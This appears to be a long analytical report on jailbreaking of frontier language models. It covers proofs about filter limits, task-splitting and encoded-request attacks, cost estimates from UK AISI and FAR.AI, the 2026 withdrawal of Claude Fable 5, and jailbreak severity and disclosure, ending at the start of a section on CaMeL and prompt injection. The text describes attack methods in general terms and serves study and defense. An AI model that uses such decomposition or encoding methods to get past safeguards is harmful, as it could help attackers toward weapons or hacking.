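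The result holds only if the puzzles are as hard as cryptographers think, and if the filter is much faster than the model and has no access to the model's internals. It also requires a model that decodes such prompts, which no developer would build on purpose. Ball and colleagues concede that their model is contrived, but reply that attackers have used artificial-looking weaknesses in real thefts before. In 2016, someone used one to steal over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network. That theft shows that an artificial-looking weakness can be exploited, but gives no reason to think that this one is likely to be.

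They prove a similar result for output filters, even those with more computing power than the model, but only for cases where the harm in an answer is hard to recognize. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by quietly steering a company away from certain kinds of customer. Clear instructions for making a weapon are much easier to spot.

These proofs show that no general method of building fast prompt filters can eliminate jailbreaks for every possible model. They don't prove that every model has a jailbreak its filter can't detect, and they don't estimate how much effort it would take to find one in a real system. They also don't apply directly to a probe like Anthropic's, which reads the model's internal numbers after the model has done the slow computation. If the model had decoded a hidden request, those numbers would presumably contain some trace of it, though nobody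 has proved that a probe would always find it. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters without access to the model's internals can't provide safety.

### Harmful tasks made of harmless parts

An attacker may not need a jailbreak. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, point out that many forbidden outputs can be assembled from permitted parts. For example, most functions in a piece of malicious software also appear in ordinary programs. Someone who knows how the parts fit together can request each one in a separate conversation, and a filter that judges each conversation on its own has no basis for blocking any of them.

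Even a system that could give only two answers, such as yes and no, could leak a whole document one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a 1,000-character text would take 8,000 questions. No single answer would contain anything forbidden for a filter to block, but a company that counted a customer's requests might well notice the volume.

The same paper also argues that a filter checking only the model's answers can't guarantee that it blocks forbidden content unless it blocks everything. A user could agree on a code with the model in which an allowed answer stands for a forbidden one, and the filter couldn't decode it. This argument assumes that the model can follow any code without mistakes and that the filter never checks the request that set up the code. Anthropic's newer filter does check the request, and Claude Opus 4's lower science scores under disguise suggest that codes still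 make a model considerably less accurate.

Splitting a task is harder to defend against because it needs no code. It mainly assumes that the attacker knows how to divide the work and combine the results. Novices, who would gain most from a dangerous answer, are the least likely to know this, and experts need less help. This was a serious practical limit in 2023, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledged.

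A year later, a second paper showed that a small AI model could do the dividing. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024), a freely available model broke each forbidden question into innocent ones, put them to a larger model guarded by a filter, and combined the replies. The researchers used multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and chemistry and measured how much the small model had learned:

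leakage = p₁ × log(p₁/p₀)

p₀ is the probability the attacker assigned to the correct answer beforehand, and p₁ is the probability afterward. With natural logarithms, a rise from 10% to 90% gives a leakage of 1.98. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold but gives only 0.02, because the attacker still doesn't know the answer.

On the biology questions, splitting leaked about twice as much information as a standard automated jailbreak, 0.95 versus 0.43 with one small model and 0.59 versus 0.28 with another. It also set off the filter less than a third as often. In chemistry, the advantage was statistically significant with only one of the two models. Answering a multiple-choice question correctly falls far short of completing a dangerous project, so the experiment shows that information leaks but not how much harm would follow.

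Glukhov and colleagues then ask what it would take to guarantee a limit on leakage. If no answer leaks more than ε on average, k answers leak at most kε, provided the answers don't reinforce one another. A company could enforce the limit by giving a real answer only some of the time and a blank one otherwise. The share of real answers would have to be

share = ε / (the most that a single answer could leak)

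Suppose a company wants no user to learn more than 1 unit from 100 questions, so it sets ε = 0.01 per question. If the worst answer would leak 0.5 units, the company could answer only 2% of the questions to which it applied the rule. Honest users asking the same questions would also get blanks 98% of the time. The paper proves that under any method that meets the guarantee, honest users can learn a lot only if what they want to know differs enough from what an attacker wants to know.

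This rules out a filter that is both useful and certain to stop dangerous knowledge from leaking. Like the time-lock result, it doesn't establish how much work an attack takes, because the guarantee has to cover the worst possible attacker and assumes the company can't tell that attacker from anyone else. The 2023 paper recommends treating misuse as a computer security problem, with access controls and monitoring of users, instead of relying on a better filter. A company that reviews a customer's requests over several weeks may recognize a project that no single conversation reveals. The customer can spread the questions over several accounts or several companies' models, but this takes more work, and each company then sees less of the project.

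## What it costs to jailbreak a leading model

Two groups have tried to measure how much work it takes to beat a real filter, which proofs about filters leave open. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) times its experts as they look for universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, estimates what an automated search would cost. In July 2026 its estimates for four leading models ranged from $58 to more than $14,200. Both groups found that some companies have made jailbreaks much harder to find while others have not. It is less clear whether those jailbreaks will stay hard to find.

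### Ten minutes, then seven hours

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares attacks that sought help with biological misuse from two models released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. Jailbreaking the earlier model took ten minutes, while jailbreaking the later one took over seven hours. Attackers could still exploit a publicly known weakness in the earlier model but needed a new technique for the later one. The second jailbreak took about 40 times as much effort and worked about as well as the first.

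Davies admits that hours of expert time are a rough measure. They don't include the years it takes to become an expert, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. AISI's testers also sometimes get help that a criminal wouldn't. For one round of biology tests, OpenAI gave them prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, its internal rules on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off some protections so that the testers could examine others separately.

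The seven-hour figure also comes from an unusually well-defended topic. When Davies's team attacked a single model, jailbreaking it took about five hours for biology and about ten minutes for other harmful topics. Recent models from different companies took anywhere from 30 minutes to five hours. AISI says topics differ because companies build some monitors for only one kind of misuse, and because topics with few legitimate uses are easier to block without obstructing honest users. Some malicious requests got an answer without a jailbreak.

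By December 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The forbidden information they extracted was about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would have given.

### Defensive work matters more than intelligence

AISI found only a weak link between how capable a model is and how well it resists jailbreaks. Some researchers had expected smarter models to resist jailbreaks by themselves, because they would understand when someone was manipulating them. AISI measured resistance with attacks from a public competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan, and compared it with each model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The R² was 0.097, which means a straight-line relationship with capability accounts for less than a tenth of the differences in resistance. Davies describes the trend as positive but slight, and far too small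 to explain a 40-fold increase. AISI attributes most of the progress to the work companies put into extra classifiers, safety training and fixing jailbreaks quickly.

The *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), from the security vendor F5, fit this view. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 97.4 for security, almost the same as Fable 5's 98.0, although its average performance score is much lower, at 23.7% compared with 59.9%.

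Capability may still matter despite a low R². The models differed in how much defensive work they had received, which could hide an effect of capability. Companies also now use capable models to attack and train their own models. But a company can't assume that its next model will be safer because it is smarter. AISI warns that a smarter model may even be easier to exploit if it understands disguised requests that a weaker monitor can't read.

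### An automated search with a price

FAR.AI collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. They include 23 ways of framing a request, 21 additions that support the framing, 17 ways of changing the request's form, and six follow-up messages. Together they allow more than 100 million combinations. FAR.AI tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that an experienced red-teamer chose.

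The *AI Security Leaderboard* describes three rounds of testing. Each combination was first tested on eight harmful requests in each of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. If it worked on at least four of the eight in a field, it was tested on 24 more in that field, and if it worked on half of those, on the full set of 72. FAR.AI called a combination universal if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%).

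| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among the expert's 500 | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The averages for Grok and Gemini are what FAR.AI spent divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. For hacking with Grok 4.5, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives an average of only $24. But an attacker needs just one jailbreak and has to make sure that it works reliably. FAR.AI therefore also estimates the cost of finding and confirming a single one, roughly as follows:

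cost = price per request × requests per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

The correction is there because ten variations on one trick give an attacker fewer chances than ten unrelated tricks. By this method, a universal hacking jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs $206 if the attacker first screens candidates on a few requests, and $954 if they test every candidate thoroughly. Hacking was Grok's cheapest field by the simple average but is the most expensive of the four vulnerable fields by this method. The order of the models stays the same throughout, so the leaderboard is more reliable for ranking companies than for estimating what an attacker would pay.

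None of these prices for Grok would deter many people. In the earlier break-even example, the attacker earned $120 per use after costs, so even a $954 search would pay for itself after eight uses.

### What an expert added

The red-teamer's combinations worked far more often than random ones. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the red-teamer's combinations were universal in at least one field, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The red-teamer's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in several fields.

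The expert's experience mostly helped to exploit the same weak points that random attacks did. Both kinds of attack tended to do best in the same fields, with a rank correlation of 0.93. None of the expert's combinations was universal on Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

In biology, the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. Defenses can improve in this field without improving in others. The expert's combinations included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four fields.

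The automated judge that scored the answers may have made biology look better defended than it was. FAR.AI's staff checked a sample and found that the judge had missed 20 of 60 successful biology jailbreaks. At that rate, a technique that worked every time would have a measured success rate of 67%, below the 75% threshold. The misses probably cluster in borderline answers, though, and FAR.AI still found universal jailbreaks for explosives, where the judge missed 27% of the successful ones.

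### A price for something nobody found

A search that finds nothing has no average cost, because the calculation would divide by zero. FAR.AI instead works out how common universal jailbreaks could be without the search having turned one up. If a share p of all combinations work, the chance that n random ones all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives, for large n,

p ≈ 3/n

With a sample of 1,000 combinations, FAR.AI can be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of combinations work. An attacker choosing at random would have to try at least 333 on average to find one that works. FAR.AI calculates that confirming a universal jailbreak takes 103 requests. Testing 333 combinations this way would take about 34,000 requests and cost $14,200, at about 41 cents per request.

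The estimate is the same for every model and field in which the search found nothing, from Fable 5 on hacking to Grok 4.5 on biology, so it reflects how long FAR.AI searched, not how strong each model is. A search ten times as long that also found nothing would raise the estimate to about $142,000 without any change to the model. The estimate is also a lower bound only for people who draw random combinations from the same 67 building blocks. Someone with a better method might spend much less.

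### The attacks FAR.AI left out

Adaptive attacks are better than the fixed ones FAR.AI tested, but FAR.AI excluded them because each one needs its own search against the live model, which would have been too expensive to repeat across so many combinations and requests. FAR.AI acknowledges that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* found a similar pattern.

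FAR.AI also tested only ordinary chat, not agents carrying out long tasks. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible.

AISI's results show how much the choice of attack matters. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but AISI had taken six hours to develop one for hacking. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step agent tasks. At an assumed $200 an hour, six hours of expert time would cost $1,200, less than a tenth of $14,200.

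The same happened with GPT-5.6. Penligent, a security company, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that AISI found universal hacking jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours. The jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks that AISI reported before release, so FAR.AI was testing improved safeguards in July. But AISI expected that further red-teaming would uncover similar jailbreaks.

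### Is this a plateau?

UK AISI's timings don't yet show whether the effort needed to jailbreak a leading model has stopped dropping back after it rises. Its experts took over seven hours to get past the safeguards on biology in one test and six hours to get past those on hacking in a later one. The six hours may well be an improvement for defenders, since topics other than biology had often taken only minutes, but a comparison between different topics can't show a trend. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such tools spread, attackers will depend less on scarce experts, and the hours an expert needs will matter less.

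FAR.AI is more optimistic. It reports that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack for which defenses already exist, and calls security "a choice, not a limit of technology." The safeguards that held up in its tests had taken more than a year of work.

This is good evidence that the makers of Grok and Gemini could catch up. It is weaker evidence that the leaders' models can stay as hard to jailbreak as they are now, because FAR.AI tested them only against kinds of attack that defenders already knew. Until the others catch up, an attacker who is refused by one model can try another, and needs to jailbreak only the easiest model that is capable of the harmful task.

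Making leading models hard to jailbreak could be useful even if they didn't stay that way. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models create an "adaptation buffer", a period between when a dangerous capability first appears and when criminals can easily use it. Governments and companies can use that period to prepare, for example by fixing vulnerable software.

### What the newest system cards report

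OpenAI and Anthropic have since released successors to the two models that held up. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the share of machine-written jailbreak prompts that each model refused without any filters around it:

| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
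| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Hacking | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

The table exaggerates the improvement, because the programs that wrote these prompts had instructions to get past GPT models, and OpenAI chose prompts that would be hard for earlier GPT models. However, half the prompts came from an attack program that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that could change their approach over several turns.

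GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores suggest that it depended heavily on its filters. Without them, it refused only about 6% of the high-risk biology attacks, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the model with its filters on. The results also fit AISI's view that capability matters less than defensive work. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest of the new models, refused more of the hacking attacks than GPT-6 Sol, though OpenAI cautions that this may be partly because Luna refuses more requests of every kind.

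OpenAI also attacked Astra with its safeguards on. In one part of this work, running the model under attack took about 200,000 hours on a standard AI chip. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that would cost $300,000, about 20 times FAR.AI's lower bound. The searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help exploit software flaws, and OpenAI added protections against them. The attack programs could read Astra's private reasoning and the internal safety rules, so an outsider without that access would probably have had to search longer. OpenAI doesn't say how many jailbreaks it found, so the cost of each is unknown.

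Four outside companies also attacked Astra and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to unlock forbidden behavior and leave the model able to do the task.

These gains came with a modest increase in refusals of harmless biology requests. The biosecurity group SecureBio found that the protected Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. OpenAI expected the hacking safeguards to cause more friction for honest users at launch than it ultimately wants.

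Anthropic's figures come mainly from people seeking rewards. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that participants in a public program made about 100,000 attempts on Fable 5 over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and only two narrower ones, which worked on specific, fairly simple tasks. By the reasoning behind FAR.AI's lower bound, this suggests that participants of similar skill would need at least 330 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's experts might still need far less time. Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and hacking, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

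### Jailbreaks kept in reserve

Reward programs can count only the jailbreaks that people are willing to report. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that a patient attacker may do better to wait, because using a jailbreak makes the company more likely to find and fix it, and the next model will be more useful to a criminal. Some skilled groups may not have started looking for jailbreaks, because current models are too weak for their purposes.

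The essay expresses the choice as a formula. Suppose a jailbreak has a half-life of h months, meaning that the chance it still works halves every h months. Suppose also that the value of using it grows by one unit each time AI capability doubles, which takes τ months. The expected value of waiting Δ months, relative to using the jailbreak now, is

U = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

The first factor falls as the attacker waits and the second rises. Their product is highest at

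Δ = h/ln 2 − τ

or at zero if that number is negative. The essay takes τ to be about 4.3 months, from measurements of how quickly the length of tasks that AI can complete is growing. This gives the following results:

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best time to wait | Chance it still works then | Expected value, compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | none | 100% | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
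| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 3.4 |

Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if a jailbreak's half-life is longer than about three months. A company could make hoarding jailbreaks pointless by retraining its filters often, but only if the changes also happen to block techniques it has never seen.

The essay's author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but gives no direct evidence. The model leaves out reasons to act at once, such as needing money or fearing that a rival will use the same technique first. If the argument is right, it weakens the evidence from reward programs and FAR.AI's toolkit, which relies mostly on public techniques. It matters less for AISI's timings, because its experts look for new jailbreaks themselves.

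In July 2026 someone claimed to have an unpublished jailbreak that works on every flagship model. Outsiders can't test a technique they haven't seen, and people disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that when a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch in June, Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. The July claim deserves little weight unless someone independent reproduces it.

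## Claude Fable 5: a model withdrawn over a jailbreak

In June 2026, Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable public model, went off the market for nearly three weeks because of a dispute over whether a jailbreak mattered. Researchers at Amazon had gotten the model to find software flaws in a way its safeguards normally blocked. US officials treated this as a national security threat, while Anthropic considered it a minor finding that weaker models could match.

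### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, together with Mythos 5, which went only to a small group of trusted organizations. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic says is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than every other model and all but the most skilled people. Only Fable 5's safeguards, therefore, kept the public from using those abilities. Anthropic had doubled the staff working on the safeguards in the month before launch. It also began keeping customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks.

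Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested the new model that week. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak and promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day and added that the hacking abilities of every company's leading models were a concern.

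On Friday, June 12, the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 p.m., requiring government approval before anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, could use either model. The rule covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, because the government treats giving a foreign national access inside the United States as an export. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

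Talks in Washington stalled the following Tuesday. Anthropic then trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

### Why officials acted

According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model within days, foreign adversaries could too. That fear was reasonable because the model had Mythos 5's underlying abilities. Officials also had reasons to distrust the company, which had given an earlier Mythos model to a foreign telecommunications firm they suspected of ties to China, though it cut the firm off when asked. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

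The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to patch or withdraw the model and that Amodei declined. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official complains that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix the problem, and Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved the release. Officials also accused Anthropic of failing to honor a recent executive order on testing advanced models, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) points out that the order was voluntary and explicitly avoided a licensing system.

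The most far-reaching demand, for safeguards nobody could bypass, is also the least well documented. Herrera and Nolan relay press accounts that officials insisted on it, but they don't name the officials or quote the demand, so it is unclear how literally anyone meant it. Axios listed a model that can't be jailbroken as one way to resolve the dispute, but warned that perfect resistance may be impossible. The other way, according to a source familiar with the administration's thinking, was for Anthropic to change its attitude.

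### Anthropic's case

Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) on the night of the order. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, and that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, known flaws. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading company could release a new one.

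Anthropic's later tests supported the claim that the finding was minor. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. An export ban on Fable 5 can't keep an ability from foreign governments if a Chinese model already provides it.

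However, the comparison covers only the flaws that Amazon's researchers happened to find, not what the same technique might have found in software with more deeply hidden flaws. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to its strongest models, but matching results on easy flaws don't establish that.

The UK's AI Security Institute reported a potentially more serious finding. Davies, who works there, wrote on launch day that its testers had made "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Within a few hours they had a technique that drew malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, the technique sometimes worked for several steps of an agent's hacking task. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) suggested that this finding had prompted the order, but most accounts point to Amazon's report.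 Three days after Davies's post, Anthropic wrote that nobody had shown it a concerning jailbreak that led to a harmful result. The two statements are compatible only if Anthropic judged that the malicious answers would not have helped a real attacker much.

### What security experts thought

Many outside experts sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, had read Amazon's report and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with it. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), she says the researchers had asked the kind of questions that network defenders would ask, and that models need to answer them. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 100 security leaders asked the government to reverse the order. They argued that the order disarmed defenders while the Chinese company Zhipu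 AI filled the gap with its own model.

Anthropic shared the report with Moussouris, whose account was not entirely favorable to the company. In the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, Moussouris says that the researchers deliberately tried to get past Fable 5's safeguards, and that further steps could have turned the model's output into code demonstrating an attack. So the safeguards did fail, but Moussouris and the government disagreed about how much that mattered.

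The British member of parliament Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight because of the order. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter relied on powers never designed for publicly available AI systems and stood on "very shaky legal ground."

### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic's defense rests on the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that it deliberately blocks. In a post published after the model's return, Anthropic sorts requests related to hacking into four groups:

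| Group | Example | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Making ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, even for an authorized security test | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, or fixing a known flaw | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Most of the margin lies in the third group. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100, and dangerous requests score at least 80. If it blocks requests that score 80 or more, a disguise that lowers a request's score by ten points will get some dangerous requests through. If it blocks everything from 50 up, the same disguise lets through only requests that originally scored 50 to 59, which are probably harmless. An attacker would need to lower the score by more than 30 points to get a dangerous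 request through.

The system also blocks every harmless request that scores between 50 and 79, even when no one is attacking. Anthropic knew this would frustrate users but accepted it so it could offer the model's other abilities widely.

Anthropic says Amazon's technique reached only into the margin. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. In the remaining cases, it says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The new classifier also interrupts routine coding and debugging more often, although Anthropic doesn't say by how much.

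The 99% figure covers only one known technique. Better evidence comes from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong, even though the earlier one had prompted the order.

When a company blocks more harmless requests to keep a wide margin, it also creates more ways to get past its safeguards without reaching anything dangerous. An official who counts every bypass as a failure would therefore judge a cautious company more harshly than one that never blocked those requests.

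Officials lifted the controls without getting a guarantee against jailbreaks, whatever they had demanded in June. Anthropic promised them earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. These promises gave the government more say before the next release but didn't make Fable 5 harder to jailbreak.

### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

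Part of the trouble in June was that neither side had an agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores each jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even expert attackers |
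| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted person keeps it secret | It is already public |

The first axis concerns hacking skill and the third skill at using AI models, so a jailbreak can be hard to operate and still very useful to an expert. The scores add up to a provisional level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If each were five times as serious, a critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a low one.

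Two rules modify the sum. A jailbreak with no capability gain stays at CJS-0, whatever its scores on the other axes. Reviewers may also raise the provisional level, for example if a jailbreak will take a long time to fix or if attackers could combine it with another one, but they may never lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a real flaw in logging software that many other programs use. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and gotten it to find this flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. A technique that found only that flaw would score zero for breadth, but reviewers could still raise the level because the draft makes an exception for new, critical flaws in widely used software.

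If a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell today, the same output gives an attacker nothing new, because every security scanner already detects the vulnerability. The capability gain is zero, so the jailbreak is at CJS-0. By the same reasoning, Amazon's technique would be at CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that it unlocked nothing that weaker models couldn't already do.

This makes sense for deciding which jailbreak a company should fix first, but it measures total danger poorly. Suppose a rival releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards. Attackers are now better off, yet a new jailbreak of the well-defended model would score lower because attackers could get the same help elsewhere. If every company's model had the same dangerous ability and the same weakness, each jailbreak might look unimportant on its own.

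The scale has drawn comparisons with CVSS, the standard system for rating flaws in ordinary software. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in two decades of such ratings. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a CVSS-style rating system. Its criteria include capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026). These closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes, so the draft's main ideas now have support beyond Anthropic. The proposal doesn't oblige governments to use the same scale, however, including the one that ordered the restrictions in June.

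### Where to send a jailbreak report

A severity scale is useful only if the people who can fix a jailbreak hear about it. Amazon's researchers could contact Anthropic directly, but most people who find a jailbreak have no such connection. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026) found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report one. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI excluded jailbreaks from any programs they had for reporting security flaws.

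In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI to report a universal jailbreak and included evidence that the model had given detailed help with a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Google directs people to feedback buttons in its products, which offer no way to describe a technique. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples.

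To report a jailbreak involving biological or chemical weapons, researchers must get into an invitation-only program and sign a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that it has already fixed. It is unclear whether signers may warn another company that the same technique works on its model. The company that receives the report grades it by criteria the researcher can't see, and it has a reason to decide that a jailbreak isn't universal, since companies like to announce that nobody has found a universal one.

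Liability may discourage companies from accepting jailbreak reports. A written record that a company knew about a danger could help someone suing it for negligence, so ignoring a report can be legally safer than answering it. People who have no good way to report a jailbreak may post it online or sell it, and criminals could then get it before the company has a fix.

The events of June led Anthropic to improve one reporting channel, and anyone can now report a hacking jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing an agreement. Researchers can publish their findings once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and they can tell other affected companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to government pressure and point out that the company's program for jailbreaks involving biological and chemical weapons is still closed. Secrecy is easier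 to justify for weapons, though, because a published technique could do more harm before every company had fixed it.

They propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports by one standard and alert every affected company and relevant government at the same time. It would keep each jailbreak secret for a limited time while companies fixed it, then publish figures on how serious jailbreaks were and how long the fixes took. Ordinary software has had a similar body, CERT/CC, since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC, but it depends on AI companies choosing to respond. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies. He therefore knows the process well, and he would benefit from more outside testing.

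### No jailbreaks, or no serious ones

If a model must have no jailbreaks, defenders will almost certainly lose. Suppose that 100 skilled teams test a model and each has an independent 10% chance of finding some narrow jailbreak. The probability that all of them fail is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Even if better safeguards cut each team's chance to 1%, at least one would succeed 63% of the time. Anthropic had made the same point at launch, and it wrote in its statement on the order that narrow jailbreaks work against every safeguard the industry uses.

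A model can meet a standard of no serious jailbreaks, at least for a time. Fable 5 may have met it in June, if Anthropic was right about both Amazon's technique and the British one. The model also held up in July, in the FAR.AI tests described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. But Anthropic thinks someone will probably find universal jailbreaks too, eventually. Even this more lenient standard therefore has to allow for occasional failures, which the company must be able to detect and fix before they do much damage.

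The more lenient standard also requires someone to decide what counts as serious. In June, Anthropic was judging its own model, and officials had good reason not to take its word. They could have asked someone independent to run the same requests on other companies' models before restricting Fable 5. The check need not have taken long, since Anthropic had already compared Amazon's results with GPT-5.5 by the night of the order.

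## CaMeL: limiting what a deceived AI agent can do

The harm an attack on an AI model does depends partly on what the model can do, which developers of AI agents can restrict in advance. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, takes this approach to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Its designers assumed that hidden instructions will sometimes deceive a model, so they limited what a deceived agent can do. CaMeL has stopped nearly all the attacks in published tests, but it makes agents slower and much less useful. It also does nothing about users who ask a model for dangerous knowledge.

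### Instructions and data in one stream

When a user asks an agent to summarize new emails, the model receives the request and the emails as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. Labeling the emails as data, or training the model to ignore commands in them, makes the model less likely to obey a hidden command, but it still might.

Filters can also miss a malicious instruction when it looks like ordinary content. If a user tells an agent to do everything on an online to-do list, an item an attacker added looks like any other. *AutoDojo* measured this effect on a GPT-4o-mini agent protected by the filter PIGuard. Adaptive attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user had specified the whole task, and 54.2% when the user had left the choice of action to outside text.

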